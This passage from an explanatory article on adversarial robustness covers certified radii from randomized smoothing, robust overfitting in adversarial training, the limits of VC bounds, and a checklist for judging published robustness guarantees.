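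With noise in n dimensions, where n is the number of features, log(1/σ) grows with n, while the formula for R does not contain n. But f must still recognize the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. Larger s allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 67% at s = 0.25 to 44% at s = 1.

For a mail filter with one cut-off, smoothing changes no predictions, and the certified radius is the distance from the score to the cut-off. The radius is still useful if the filter abstains whenever it is smaller than the distance an attacker can move the score. In the example with r = 0.05, a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would abstain on every presented score between 0.45 and 0.55 and make no mistakes. The attacker could respond by pushing any message with an original score between 0.4 and 0.6 into that range, so the filter might have to abstain on 20% of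 its mail.

Smoothed image classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the label, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the 2019 system abstained 12% of the time when it voted over 100 noisy copies of each one, and 1% of the time with 10,000.

### Robust accuracy on training and test data

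Most defended networks have no certificate. Researchers estimate their robust accuracy by attacking them, usually with projected gradient descent. The estimate is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower the estimate. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalization gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, under the same attack.

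*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an early measurement of the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A large network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories, fitted the training set completely even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so the failure was mostly in robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same approach reached about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test.

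Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test error throughout training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, the error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the robust training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on two other data sets.

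Stopping training early prevents most of the increase in robust error. TRADES, a more elaborate training method, had a published robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues matched it with ordinary adversarial training, reaching 43.2% by keeping the best version of the network. They chose that version by its performance on the test set, so this figure is slightly optimistic. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Of the other remedies they tried, only adding unlabelled data clearly beat early stopping, and its results varied widely during training.

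Robust overfitting is still an active problem in 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests whether networks memorize images that they cannot learn robustly. It shuffles the labels of a hard subset of the training images and then trains a ResNet-18 adversarially. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled subset. Its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels, so the correct labels for the hard images had contributed almost nothing useful. Shuffling the labels of the same number of easier images made test performance much worse.

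Another 2026 paper, *Learning What Not to Learn*, measures robust accuracy on classes of images that were absent from training. It trains only the text prompts of a model that connects images with text. Averaged over 11 data sets, with changes of up to 4 levels, the defended model had 27.5% robust accuracy on the classes used in training and 15.7% on new ones. An attack designed for this defence lowered these figures to 23.6% and 13.7%. Part of the gap between old and new classes arises because the new ones are harder even without an attack, with 39% ordinary accuracy against 60%. This gap is different from the usual one between training and test images.

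### Do VC bounds explain the gap?

For large networks, the VC bounds are too weak to predict these results. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Hanneke and Shaeiri's explicit bound on expected robust error, 60d/(m + 1), is below 1 only if d is at most 833. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the VC dimension of such networks is typically at least on the order of the number of weights. The theorem also assumes two labels, exact RERM and a vote over many classifiers, while adversarial training produces one network with ten labels and only approximates RERM.

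A fixed dimension also cannot explain when the overfitting begins, because the set of functions that a network can represent stays the same throughout training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error rose by eight points after reaching its lowest value. Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of the network did not remove robust overfitting. An explanation has to involve the data and the training process, as the experiment with shuffled labels does by identifying particular images that the network memorizes.

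Montasser sees a parallel between the large gaps in practice and the classes with d = 1 on which RERM fails however much data it has. These classes show that such overfitting is possible, but they were built for the proof, and nobody has shown that neural networks fail for the same reason.

The distribution of the data can matter more than the dimension. Besides their result on Gaussian clouds, Schmidt and colleagues analysed inputs whose features are all +1 or −1, a simplified model of the nearly black-and-white MNIST images. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 first removes small perturbations, so the classifier no longer needs the extra examples. Adding this step to a network also reduced the number of examples it needed on real MNIST images. This may explain why MNIST is so much easier than CIFAR-10, where rounding would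 destroy most of the picture.

Other general bounds have a similar limitation. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), earlier work showed that bounds on robust generalization must depend on the input dimension unless they assume additional structure.

Bagging might help in practice, since its theoretical guarantee does not rely on uniform convergence for robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote over networks, each adversarially trained on a random part of the data, can improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting. There seems to be no published test of the 2026 methods on neural networks.

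The benefit would probably be limited. Each network would see about half of the data, which may worsen its overfitting. Voting helps when the networks have different weak points, but the lower bound for Gaussian clouds holds for every learning algorithm, including votes. Its proof uses only one perturbation per class, which fools any classifier trained on too few examples. A fair test would attack the vote as a whole and compare it with a single network trained with early stopping and the same amount of computation.

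### A checklist for reading a guarantee

These questions help to decide what a published guarantee means for a particular system.

1. What is the order of moves? Write down everything that happens to an input before the prediction, including noise, edits and preprocessing, and compare it with the theorem. Do the same for the training data. If the system retrains on inputs that attackers have altered, a theorem that assumes clean training data no longer applies.
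2. What counts as a loss? It may be a mistake on the presented input, a mistake on any permitted version of it, or a change of label. Check whether abstaining is free, because an attacker may be able to force it.
3. What is the benchmark? Estimate its value on real data before looking at the regret. If the best classifier in H has a robust error of 10%, a learner with zero regret relative to that benchmark may still fail on 10% of inputs.
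4. What does the learner need to know about μ or U? Some methods need samples from μ, and others need every permitted change to each training input. Ask where this information would come from, and whether an attacker could act outside it, for example by rotating an image when U covers only changes to pixel values.
5. Which dimension appears in the bound? Calculate it for the class actually in use. A bound in d may also contain d*, the number of features or log(1/σ), and any of these can be much larger than d.
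6. How large are the constants? Put the real number of rounds or examples into the bound, with its logarithms. If the result is above 100% error, or above T mistakes, the theorem describes a rate of improvement and gives no guarantee at that size. If the paper hides the constant, treat the result as a rough guide.
7. What does the method cost to run? Count the calls to RERM or ERM during training and the passes through the model for each prediction. For neural networks, also check whether the theorem assumes an exact minimizer.
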